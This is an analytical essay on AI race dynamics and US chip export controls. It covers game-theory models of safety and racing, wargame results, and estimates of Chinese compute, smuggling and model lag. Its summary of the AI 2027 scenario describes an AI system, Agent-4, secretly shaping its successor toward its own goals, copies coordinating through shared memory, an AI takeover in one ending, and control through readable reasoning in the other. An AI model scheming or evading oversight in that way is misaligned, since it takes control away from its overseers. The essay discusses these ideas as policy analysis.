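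Under an agreement like that, the leader's head start protects it against cheating. Suppose both sides halt, but the rival secretly continues at full pace for three months before anyone notices. The leader's eight-month lead shrinks to five months, and it can restart from there. If its lead had been two months, the rival would already be a month ahead. Denying the rival chips could therefore make it safer for the leader to sign, because a slower rival gains less by cheating. But China would have no such protection. If the United States cheated for three months, China would go from eight months behind to 11, so it has good reason to demand stricter inspections than the United States needs.

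This simplified example treats the pace of progress as constant, although AI that helps with research could speed up either side. It assumes that both sides know the size of the lead. It also ignores imitation, which would help the rival less as it approached a leader that had stopped. If the rival moved at full pace until it was three months behind and at half pace after that, it would take 11 months to catch up instead of eight.

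The example's biggest omission is that the rival doesn't react to the leader, except where the example assigns the rival a new speed. Game theorists have built models in which both sides make choices.

### When a bigger lead makes the leader safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

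A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the team with the highest capability wins, and its safety is

s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1,

where Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams. To see why, consider the second team's choice. It can win only if it sets its safety lower than the leader's by more than Δ. That costs it Δ in the chance that its AI works. In return it avoids losing, which is worth e times the leader's level of safety. When the leader's safety is Δ/e, the cost and the benefit are equal, so the second team leaves things as they are. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would overtake it.

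For example, a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 give a safety level of 0.4, so there is a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the gap raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. This is probably the clearest argument for denial in the literature. But if the measures that double the gap also double enmity, safety falls back to 0.4. The follower's enmity is what matters here, because the follower decides whether to cut corners. That is a problem for chip controls, which could well make Chinese developers and officials more hostile.

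The formula also supports the point about domestic competitors. Δ is the gap between the top two teams, so if both are American, slowing a Chinese team in third place does nothing for the leader's safety. This follows partly from the assumption that every team has the same enmity. Suppose an American team is 0.2 behind with an enmity of 0.25, and a Chinese team is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.9. By the same reasoning, the American team would allow the leader a safety level of 0.8, but the Chinese team would allow only 0.33. A Chinese team in third place could therefore be the main source of pressure on the leader if it dreads an American victory enough.

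The model depends heavily on the assumption that the leader gains nothing from winning by a wide margin and would suffer from a disaster like everyone else. The leader therefore uses its entire lead for safety. A real company can use a lead to win customers, raise money or get further ahead. Armstrong and colleagues therefore show how cautious a leader could be and still win, but a real leader may choose to be much less cautious.

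They also found that knowledge of capabilities can be dangerous. The risk is lowest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If every team knows, a leader with a rival close behind knows it has to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found more mixed effects in a model of states racing for a dangerous military technology. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. On balance, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small edge in performance makes victory much more likely. People who expect the first superintelligence to give its owner permanent dominance are describing a highly decisive race.

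### When the follower gambles

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the more capable team always wins, and gambling is never worthwhile for the follower. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the follower a real chance of winning with inferior technology, which can reverse the result.

Two states compete to be the first to use a technology that would bring a decisive military or political advantage. Each state's knowledge is at level 1, 2 or 3, and in each period it may rise a level by chance. A state can wait or use a version of the technology that its knowledge allows. Below level 3, the most powerful version available carries a substantial risk of disaster. A state at level 2 can instead use a weaker version that it understands better, with a smaller risk. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can use it safely. The winner gets 0, the loser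 gets −e, where e is again enmity, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. Since e is less than 1, both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

At level 1, the follower has no safe way to compete. It can use a crude version and risk a disaster, or wait and probably lose. If it catches up to level 2, it can use equally powerful technology at lower risk. Whether it takes the risk at level 1 depends on e × p, where p measures how well the crude version works.

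- If e × p is very small (no more than twice the risk of the safer version), both states wait until they have mastered the technology, and there is no risk.
- If it is somewhat bigger, the follower waits while it is behind. The danger rises if it catches up, so a gap is safer than a tie.
- Above a further threshold, the follower gambles while it is behind. A gap is then more dangerous than a tie.

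The risk-free case is fragile. In one illustration, where the safer version has a 1% risk of disaster and enmity is 0.5, that case disappears once p is above about 4%. The paper proves the full pattern only for certain ranges of risk and speed, though its numerical calculations suggest the pattern holds more widely. The paper is a preliminary draft, but the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group, has published the same main result in its summary of *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

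In this model, a follower is dangerous when it is hostile and only moderately behind. It can also make the leader reckless, because the leader may use the technology early to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. When a follower has almost no chance of winning, it gives up, and the risk is often at its lowest. More enmity never makes anyone safer in the model, and the paper warns against concluding that outsiders should widen or narrow the gap, since reducing enmity may work better.

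For chip controls, this means that a moderate lead over a resentful China could be worse than either a tie or a huge lead. The controls might still help by lowering p, since a developer with few chips can do less with a crude system, but they could also raise e. A lot also depends on whether a follower in AI can win by gambling. China can't gain much by rushing out a worse system if the most capable one always prevails, but it could gain a great deal if a developer can leap ahead by letting a poorly tested AI automate its research.

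There is some evidence that people behave like this. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and that players also responded to what their opponent had done before. Players in an experiment aren't governments and don't face a real catastrophe, but this is at least a sign that followers' gambling isn't just a product of the mathematical models.

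Stafford and colleagues find that safety research can make states more willing to use a dangerous technology, which complicates Rendall and colleagues' proposal to share such research. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states use the most powerful version they can if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the follower can hold back while it is behind, and above 20% the leader can too. Research that cut the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both states to use a technology they might otherwise have left alone. Large improvements in safety still help, and so do small ones when enmity is high, because hostile states would have used the technology anyway. The result weakens the idea that sharing safety research is always harmless, but it is more a reason to be careful about what to share and when than a reason to stop.

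### The commitment problem

A country that expects to become much weaker has a reason to act while it is still strong, even if both sides would prefer a deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the country gaining strength can't bind itself to be generous later. Stafford and colleagues point out that the pressure on both states to use a risky technology early resembles the incentive for a preventive attack.

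Suppose the future balance of power is worth 100 points. Today the follower would have a 40% chance of winning a confrontation and would lose 15 points by fighting, so confrontation is worth 25 points to it. In two years, after the leader has pulled ahead, the follower's chance will be 10%. A confrontation would then be worth −5, so the follower would have to accept whatever the leader offered. The leader could promise it 30 points forever, and both would be better off than if they fought. But in two years nothing would force the leader to keep that promise. If the follower doesn't believe the promise, confrontation now looks better to it than waiting for the 30 points.

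A country that expects to lose power might act early through sabotage, a move against Taiwan or the use of an AI system before it is ready. Acting early makes sense only if the coming loss is large, fast, easy to foresee and hard to reverse, and if a confrontation today has some chance of success. Nuclear weapons weaken the case for acting early, because a country that can destroy its rival's cities keeps a lot of bargaining power even if its AI is worse. They weaken it less if Chinese leaders think American AI could find and disable their nuclear forces.

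How a government practises denial therefore matters. If Washington announces that it wants a permanent and growing lead, it tells Beijing that China's position will only get worse. A control that Washington would lift in return for verified limits gives Beijing a reason to wait, provided Beijing believes the offer. The US government's changing explanations for the H20 ban are unlikely to have made such an offer more believable.

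### When rivals can hold back

People who think a race is unavoidable often treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes this model for AGI (AI that matches people at most mental work), arguing that supporters of racing overestimate the benefits and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

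The disagreement is largely about how dangerous it is to race alone. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 points to each side. If racing while the other side holds back is worth 4, each side will be tempted to race. If the risk of losing control of the AI cuts that to 2, neither side wants to race alone, and each only needs to be confident that the other is holding back. Agreements are much easier to keep in this second situation, but both governments have to believe in the danger, because one that doesn't will still be tempted to race.

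A model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) supports the same conclusion. As *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarizes it, two companies choose how fast to advance, and going too fast could cause a disaster for both. They can race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. Holding back is harder when capabilities are hidden, because neither company can be sure the other is doing the same.

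Stafford and Trager (2022) find in *The IAEA Solution* that a leader and a follower can sometimes keep a pact without outside enforcement if the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being ahead are high, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and inspects them for signs of weapons work.

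This partly answers McGuire's case for maximum pressure. Widening the lead could help if the gap is too small for a pact, but it could also make the gap too large for one. Stafford and Trager's pact also requires the leader to give the follower something useful. A policy of denial could fit this model if Washington were willing to trade some of the technology it had withheld.

### Who a restriction delays

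All of these models either take the size of the gap as given or set it by chance. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks how much withholding an AI model, rather than chips, delays the people the withholding is aimed at. A developer has a model that could be used for harm and must decide whether to keep control of it or release it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

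Withholding an AI model matters only until people find a substitute, for example by stealing it or using a foreign model. Commey gives each group a yearly rate, λ, at which it finds one, so the average wait is 1/λ years. In his main example, sophisticated adversaries such as state agencies have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years, while defenders, such as the people who maintain software and repair its weaknesses, have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. Withholding the model therefore delays defenders more than adversaries. After a year, an adversary has a 61% chance of having a substitute, compared with 50% for a defender.

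The developer may still have good reason not to release the AI model, because many less capable criminals would have no substitute and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Commey ran his mathematical model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and keeping control of the AI model was the best policy in 18% of them. When he narrowed or widened the range of assumptions, the figure moved between 8% and 32%. These percentages reflect his choice of assumptions and are not probabilities. His analysis is mainly useful for considering who gets delayed. Chip controls might similarly hold back a Chinese university more than a large company that can afford to rent chips abroad.

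In Commey's method, the rates for a group's independent routes to a substitute add up, so closing only one route may add little delay. If, for illustration, the adversaries' rate of 0.95 were made up of 0.5 for smuggling, 0.3 for renting and 0.15 for making their own, closing the smuggling route would raise the average wait from about one year to 2.2 years. Closing the rental route as well would raise it to 6.7 years. Most of the delay comes from the second closure, which supports Anthropic's view that governments should close all the gaps. However, Commey lets each group choose how hard to look, and his equations imply that a group will put more effort into the remaining routes when others close.

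Chip controls can slow a developer even if many chips get through, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of them. Models are harder to protect in this respect, since a rival needs to steal only one copy.

### Intelligence Rising

Mathematical models leave out most of politics. Role-playing games include some of it, but they are much harder to interpret. The best-documented game on this subject is Intelligence Rising, in which players act as governments and companies racing to build AI that would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) describe 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

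The usual game has four teams, two playing states and two playing technology companies. Each turn represents about two years. Teams choose their actions before they know what the others have done. A team has two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, and decides how to divide its research effort. It can keep its policy actions or its research choices secret. Players compete for talent, money, and military, cyber and diplomatic power. A facilitator decides what happens, often with dice, and a final roll usually determines whether the most advanced AI is safe.

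Races developed in most games, and in "quite a few" the second-place side attacked to stop the leader from finishing. Players agreed to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly in only a few games. In those games the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one of them cheated. The best outcomes tended to follow years of building trust and a treaty with strong verification. The facilitators also concluded that agreements protecting each state's autonomy were often necessary, since a state that expected to lose its independence had a strong reason to attack. The commitment problem thus arose in play as well as in the mathematical models.

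In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team with the most advanced AI the chance to delay using it, but no team ever did so because of an immediate safety concern. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to, so one might expect them to be more cautious than real executives. A few groups did pause development at an earlier stage, often with good results.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also found that disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI without stopping it, and caused instability and mistrust. But their example is a Chinese blockade of Taiwan that cuts off American companies, not an export control. In about a third of the more recent games, compute was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, which led to an invasion and the seizure of TSMC's factories. The games are therefore better evidence that players see chips as worth fighting over than evidence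 about export controls.

These results are not a forecast. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of the players' actions and wrote the paper. They had filled in a standard report for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory. They deliberately made AI progress faster than they expected actual progress to be, and designed the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. The races in the games are therefore little evidence of how likely a real one is. The in-person games took place in Europe, the United States and Singapore, and players from Europe and America often had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave. In these games China was at least as careful about safety as the United States, but this could easily reflect the players' own views. Nobody ran matched games with and without chip controls, the obvious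 way to test denial.

### The slowdown in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, describes in detail how an American lead might be used. By late summer 2027 in the scenario, the leading American company, OpenBrain, has 20% of the world's compute. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has 10%, is two months behind and is advancing at half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has too few chips. By the formula at the start of this section, OpenBrain could halt for about four months before DeepCent caught up.

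In the scenario, tighter export controls make the gap more likely to grow, but they don't produce a deal. China wants an arms control treaty because it fears losing, as McGuire would predict, but American diplomats refuse because Washington would rather increase its lead. Meanwhile, Chinese hawks call for action against Taiwan. These events all happen in the same month, and they illustrate both the hope that pressure will bring China to negotiate and the two main objections to it.

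The story splits into two endings after OpenBrain discovers that its newest system, Agent-4, is trying to make its successor serve Agent-4's own goals. In the race ending, OpenBrain clears Agent-4 and carries on, and AI systems eventually take over. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, finds more evidence against it and replaces it. In *stanislavkrym's shortform*, a reader of the story writes that China keeps racing in both endings because it can't risk falling further behind.

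The replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. In the scenario's account, quoted in *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, OpenBrain doesn't trust Safer-1 but can control it because its reasoning is visible. AI systems do most of the research and all of the programming, while people read the reports and argue over whether each step is safe. The scenario assumes that a few months of this would be worth many years of work by hundreds of top human researchers, which makes a short lead far more valuable.

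The slowdown ending also removes domestic competition, because the leading American company merges with its former rivals. Before the story splits into its two endings, the White House considers seizing the trailing American companies' data centres and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share of world compute from 20% to 50%. A company with five times DeepCent's compute and no close American rival could put a lot of effort into safety without losing its lead. In the story, that lead depends on a government willing to reorganise the whole industry as well as on chip controls.

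Kokotajlo and his co-authors admit that "much of this is guesswork". They wrote the race ending first, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. Because they chose that outcome, the hopeful ending doesn't show that a lead of a few months would probably be enough. It also depends on Safer-1's written reasoning being a faithful record of what the system is doing. If it weren't, OpenBrain could spend its whole lead on safety research and still end up with another Agent-4.

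## Estimates of how much compute the controls deny China

In *AI 2027*, the leading Chinese company has a tenth of the world's compute. Estimates of the actual share held by all of China are not much higher. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14% of the roughly 20 million that the main chip designers have produced. Chinese companies make only about a third of China's compute themselves and get about half by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

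### Adding up China's chips

An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100. Analysts divide a chip's 8-bit speed by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. An H20 has about 15% of an H100's speed, so the 1.5 million H20s that China legally bought count as about 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk adds up four sources of compute, mostly through the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Share of total |
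|---|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |

The figures for Chinese production and legal imports rest largely on company reports. For smuggled and rented chips, ChinaTalk set a plausible range for each unknown quantity and ran a simulation that drew values from those ranges many thousands of times. The result depends heavily on the ranges, and ChinaTalk claims only that its total is right to within a factor of ten. A second ChinaTalk analysis estimated the total from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also came to about 2.8 million.

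Official Chinese figures are lower. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the government counted 788 exaflops of 16-bit computing in June 2025, or about 800,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million inside China is from some months later and includes smuggled chips. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to an official speech that gave a total of 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025. If that is also 16-bit computing, it is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, fairly close to ChinaTalk's count.

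Peak speed undervalues the H20, which has strong memory, and overvalues Huawei's chips. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's Ascend 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance in practice, although its rated peak speed is more than 60% of the H100's.

### Why the percentages differ

Most of the debate is about a much smaller number than 14%. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures match the high case in McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from December 2025. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, while Nvidia would make 6.75 million and then about 10 million. Huawei's percentage falls even though its chip production doubles, because Nvidia's chips improve in speed much more quickly than Huawei's. In McGuire's central case, Huawei makes half as many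 chips and would produce about 2% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

McGuire called his high case aggressive because it put Huawei's 2025 output at 800,000 chips, twice the highest public estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has since made 800,000 its central estimate for that year. For 2026, it expects 1.5 million chips from Huawei, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and 5.9 million from Nvidia, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would then provide just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's, so the figure Anthropic quotes now looks like a reasonable central estimate for 2026.

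In his later essay on AI talks, McGuire wrote that China would produce about 2% as much computing power as American firms in 2026. He gave no calculation, but the figure is consistent with his central case, though it compares whole industries instead of two companies. By his rough figures for 2025, adding Cambricon, another Chinese designer, would raise the Chinese total by about 12%, while adding Google would raise the American total by about 34%. Together, they would lower a ratio of 4% to about 3.3%, and a ratio of 2% to about 1.7%.

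The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, also compares Huawei with the whole American industry. It estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, or 1 to 2% of the American total of 6.89 million, as cited by Feith in a piece for the Hudson Institute. Even if a B300 counts as 3.5 H100s, the top of Huawei's range is about 560,000 H100-equivalents, well below Epoch's figure for the company.

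| Estimate | China's side | America's side | China's output as a share of America's |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire's high case, 2026 | 2 million Huawei chips | 6.75 million Nvidia chips | 4% |
| McGuire's high case, 2027 | 4 million Huawei chips | about 10 million Nvidia chips | 2% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 1.5 million Huawei chips | 5.9 million Nvidia chips | just under 4% |
| McGuire's later essay, 2026 | all Chinese output | all American firms | about 2% |
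| Institute for Progress, 2026 | Huawei | all American output | 1 to 2% |

All these percentages cover a single year's production. China's share of the world's existing compute is much higher because it includes the American chips that Chinese companies have bought, smuggled or rented.

Anthropic also says that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China if it tightened its restrictions. It cites only "one study" for this figure and doesn't give the assumptions. ChinaTalk's numbers allow a rough check. The rest of the world has about six times as much compute as China, and the ratio would rise to about ten if China lost all the compute it rents. So an 11-fold gap is plausible if it refers to all the compute each country can use.

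The Institute for Progress estimates a much bigger American advantage, 21 to 49 times, because it counts only compute produced in 2026 and assumes that China imports and smuggles no chips. The range depends on whether developers use the faster 4-bit arithmetic that Nvidia's Blackwell chips offer. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would shrink the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. In another estimate by the institute, allowing sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip, would reduce the advantage from 31 times to less than four. These ratios are therefore mostly forecasts under different policies, and a supporter of controls can get a large ratio by assuming that the controls work perfectly.

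### What holds back Chinese production

High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, and Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips will use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and half will use slower, more ordinary memory. Only 240,000 will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on the Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

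Processors are easier to come by. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave Huawei all of its advanced capacity. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and an Ascend 910C contains two processor dies.)

Epoch splits the gap between Nvidia and a Huawei that uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory into two parts, the supply of memory and the compute that each company gets from a gigabyte of it:

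- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its total is about 200 times Huawei's.
- In 2028, it has 11 times as much memory and gets nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, so its total is about 100 times Huawei's.

As Chinese companies make more memory, the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter more. They are weak largely because SMIC, which makes them, can't buy extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. It prints fine patterns by exposing the same layer several times on older machines, which is slow and expensive. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch doubts that China will have its own extreme-ultraviolet machines before 2030.

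The other difficulty is yield, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the yield is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch gives the example of a phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, an AI die of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of only 12%. This probably explains why Huawei reduced its dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400 in the Ascend 950. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, that would double the yield from about 18% to 35%, although each die would do less.

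Controls on chipmaking tools take effect slowly, and Chinese chipmakers have used the time to stock up. In 2024, Chinese companies legally bought $38 billion of equipment from five leading toolmakers, 66% more than in 2022, according to BusinessLIVE's *China bought nearly $40bn in chip gear despite Western curbs* (2025). Because American, Japanese and Dutch rules differed, non-American toolmakers could sell to some Chinese companies that their American competitors were barred from supplying.

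But the effects of tool controls also last longer. An AI chip is outdated within a few years, while a lithography machine can make new chips for much longer. Without the most advanced machines, SMIC will probably stay at processes of 5 to 7 nanometres until at least 2030. If the United States and its allies allowed sales of those machines, Chinese factories would still need years to install them and learn to use them well.

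Huawei hopes to get around the limits of lithography by stacking processor dies, and export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding them. It doesn't plan to do this with its AI chips until 2030. Epoch also considered an optimistic case for Chinese memory, with 18 times as much capacity in 2030 as in 2026. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. That single year's output would be more than four times as much compute as ChinaTalk thinks all of China has now.

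### Legal sales and smuggling

The H20 accounts for about half of the compute China has imported legally. The H200 could have added far more. In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee revealed that companies had asked to send 3.4 million H200s and similar AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000. The approved chips alone would have provided roughly as much compute as all the chips in ChinaTalk's count that were made by Chinese companies.

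Very few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that none had arrived by May, and that a Commerce official described shipments as very few in July. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to a company statement in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments*. Tom's Hardware puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at zero and reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026.

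Beijing caused some of this shortage by discouraging purchases of the H200. In December 2025, McGuire thought China's refusal to import the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. Whatever Beijing's motive, it would be wrong to count every H200 that China lacks as compute denied by American controls.

Smuggling has probably brought more compute into China than legal sales of the H20 have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One method starts with cases in which chips allegedly left legitimate supply chains, adjusts for false claims and undetected smuggling, and gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the likely sales of each and gives about 700,000. The rough agreement is reassuring, but both methods depend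 on guesses about things that smugglers try to hide.

Estimates of how many chips have been smuggled depend most on the share that has been detected. Epoch's central guess is that the authorities and journalists have detected about a quarter, a figure based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the known cases brought a hypothetical 150,000 H100-equivalents to China, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

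The alleged smuggling cases on Epoch's list total about 280,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly 90% of that. The larger involves Supermicro, an American server maker. Federal prosecutors charged one of its co-founders and two others over $2.5 billion of servers that allegedly went to a front company. The prosecutors specifically allege that servers worth $510 million reached China, and more generally that most of what the front company ordered at the defendants' direction did too. These are still allegations, though Epoch gives an indictment more weight than a news report. When the charges became public, ChinaTalk raised its central estimate of smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

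The other case is Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to the Bloomberg reporting that Epoch used. The roughly 50,000 unaccounted for may have gone to China, but the gap doesn't prove it, and Epoch's model includes the possibility that none did. American agencies say they began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a CNBC headline on the Council on Foreign Relations website. Reports in November 2026 linked Nvidia's former chief executive to a former Megaspeed executive, which led to calls for an inquiry into what Nvidia knew. Those reports don't establish that the missing chips reached China or that Nvidia knew of any smuggling.

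The better-established cases are much smaller. A plea deal involving a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s. So there is strong evidence of smuggling but only weak evidence of its scale.

### Renting abroad

Chinese companies probably get more compute by renting chips than by smuggling them. Renting was generally legal before the rule of November 2026. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably rent in the United States too, but prefer other countries because American agencies can more easily monitor domestic activity.

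Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that rented chips could make up a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. ChinaTalk's central estimate is already higher, at 36%. The low end of its range for rented chips, 600,000, would give a share of about a quarter if its other estimates are right, so the two sources don't really contradict each other. Cloud providers could settle the question, but according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, they don't publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

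The chips in a training run need fast connections to each other, which they have if they are in the same building. Their distance from the engineers matters much less. So the delay in sending data over long distances is not a convincing reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs. If Carnegie is right about Alibaba and ByteDance, some of China's most important training already runs on rented chips.

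### China without the controls

The compute that the controls deny China is the difference between what it has and what it would have had without them. Nobody can observe what it would have had, but there are three rough guides to how many American chips it would buy in a year.

- The Institute for Progress estimated in late 2025 that China would buy more than two million chips over the following year if there were no restrictions, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports.
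- Companies applied to send 3.4 million chips in six months, although applicants who expect to get only part of what they request have a reason to ask for more.
- Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20 to 25% of its revenue in China. The same share of its 2026 output would be about five million H100-equivalents.

Losing two to five million H100-equivalents a year is a lot for a country that has about 2.8 million in total. The net loss is probably smaller, because companies that could buy chips freely would rent and smuggle fewer of them. But these figures leave out the processors that TSMC might still be making for Huawei without any controls, as it did until 2020. American companies would also have fewer chips if Nvidia sold more to China, since it can barely meet American demand. And some of China's own production might not exist without the investment that the controls encouraged.

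Estimating how much capability China loses along with the compute is harder still. The compute needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (Center for a New American Security, 2025). At that rate, a developer with a sixth of the leader's compute would match the leader's models about 21 months later (log₂ 6 × 8). Yet ChinaTalk and McGuire put China's actual lag at only six to eight months.

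The difference probably has several causes. Chinese developers can copy methods and distil American models. The sixfold gap compares China with the rest of the world, but a single model depends on how much compute one company can bring together. Companies also use much of their compute for work other than training their best model. OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research, and every developer needs chips to serve its customers. A chip shortage may therefore limit how many experiments a Chinese company can run, or how many people can use its models, before it affects the quality of the company's best model.

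## Measurements of how far Chinese models lag

Researchers measure the lag in months by taking the best available Chinese model and finding when an American model first did equally well. Exact matches are rare because companies release models every few weeks or months and scores jump between releases, so the measured lag depends on which American model researchers count from.

Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, scores 139.3, which is between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6, released on 12 September 2024) and o1 (142.7, released on 17 December 2024).

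- Counting from o1-mini, the last leading American model that R1 had matched, R1 was just over four months behind.
- Counting from o1, which R1 hadn't matched, it was about one month behind.
- A straight line between the two American scores reaches R1's score in late October, which puts R1 about three months behind.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 prefers to fit smooth trend lines to the data because the other two methods overstate or understate the lag. But the scores are uncertain, and R1's could be about two points too high or too low. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so two points correspond to nearly two months of progress.

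For each day since 2023, Epoch calculated how long ago the leading American model was no better than that day's best Chinese model. For models released up to December 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. Epoch seems to count from the release of the last American model that the Chinese one matched, since the minimum is four months. This choice gives the longer lag.

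Release dates can also change the measured lag a lot. On 20 April 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 6.1 points below the best American model. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. At a rate of 14 points a year, this increased the Chinese lag from about five months to nearly seven.

### The 2026 estimates

CAISI (2026), the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. It treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability, θ, each task has a difficulty, δ, and the chance of success is

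p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI finds the values that best fit the results, then puts ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten. V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If GPT-5.5 solves a task nine times in ten, V4 Pro should solve it about four times in ten.

DeepSeek's own tests put V4 Pro level with American models only two months old. CAISI's results show where the difference comes from.

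| Benchmark | V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Translating programs (PortBench, unpublished) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
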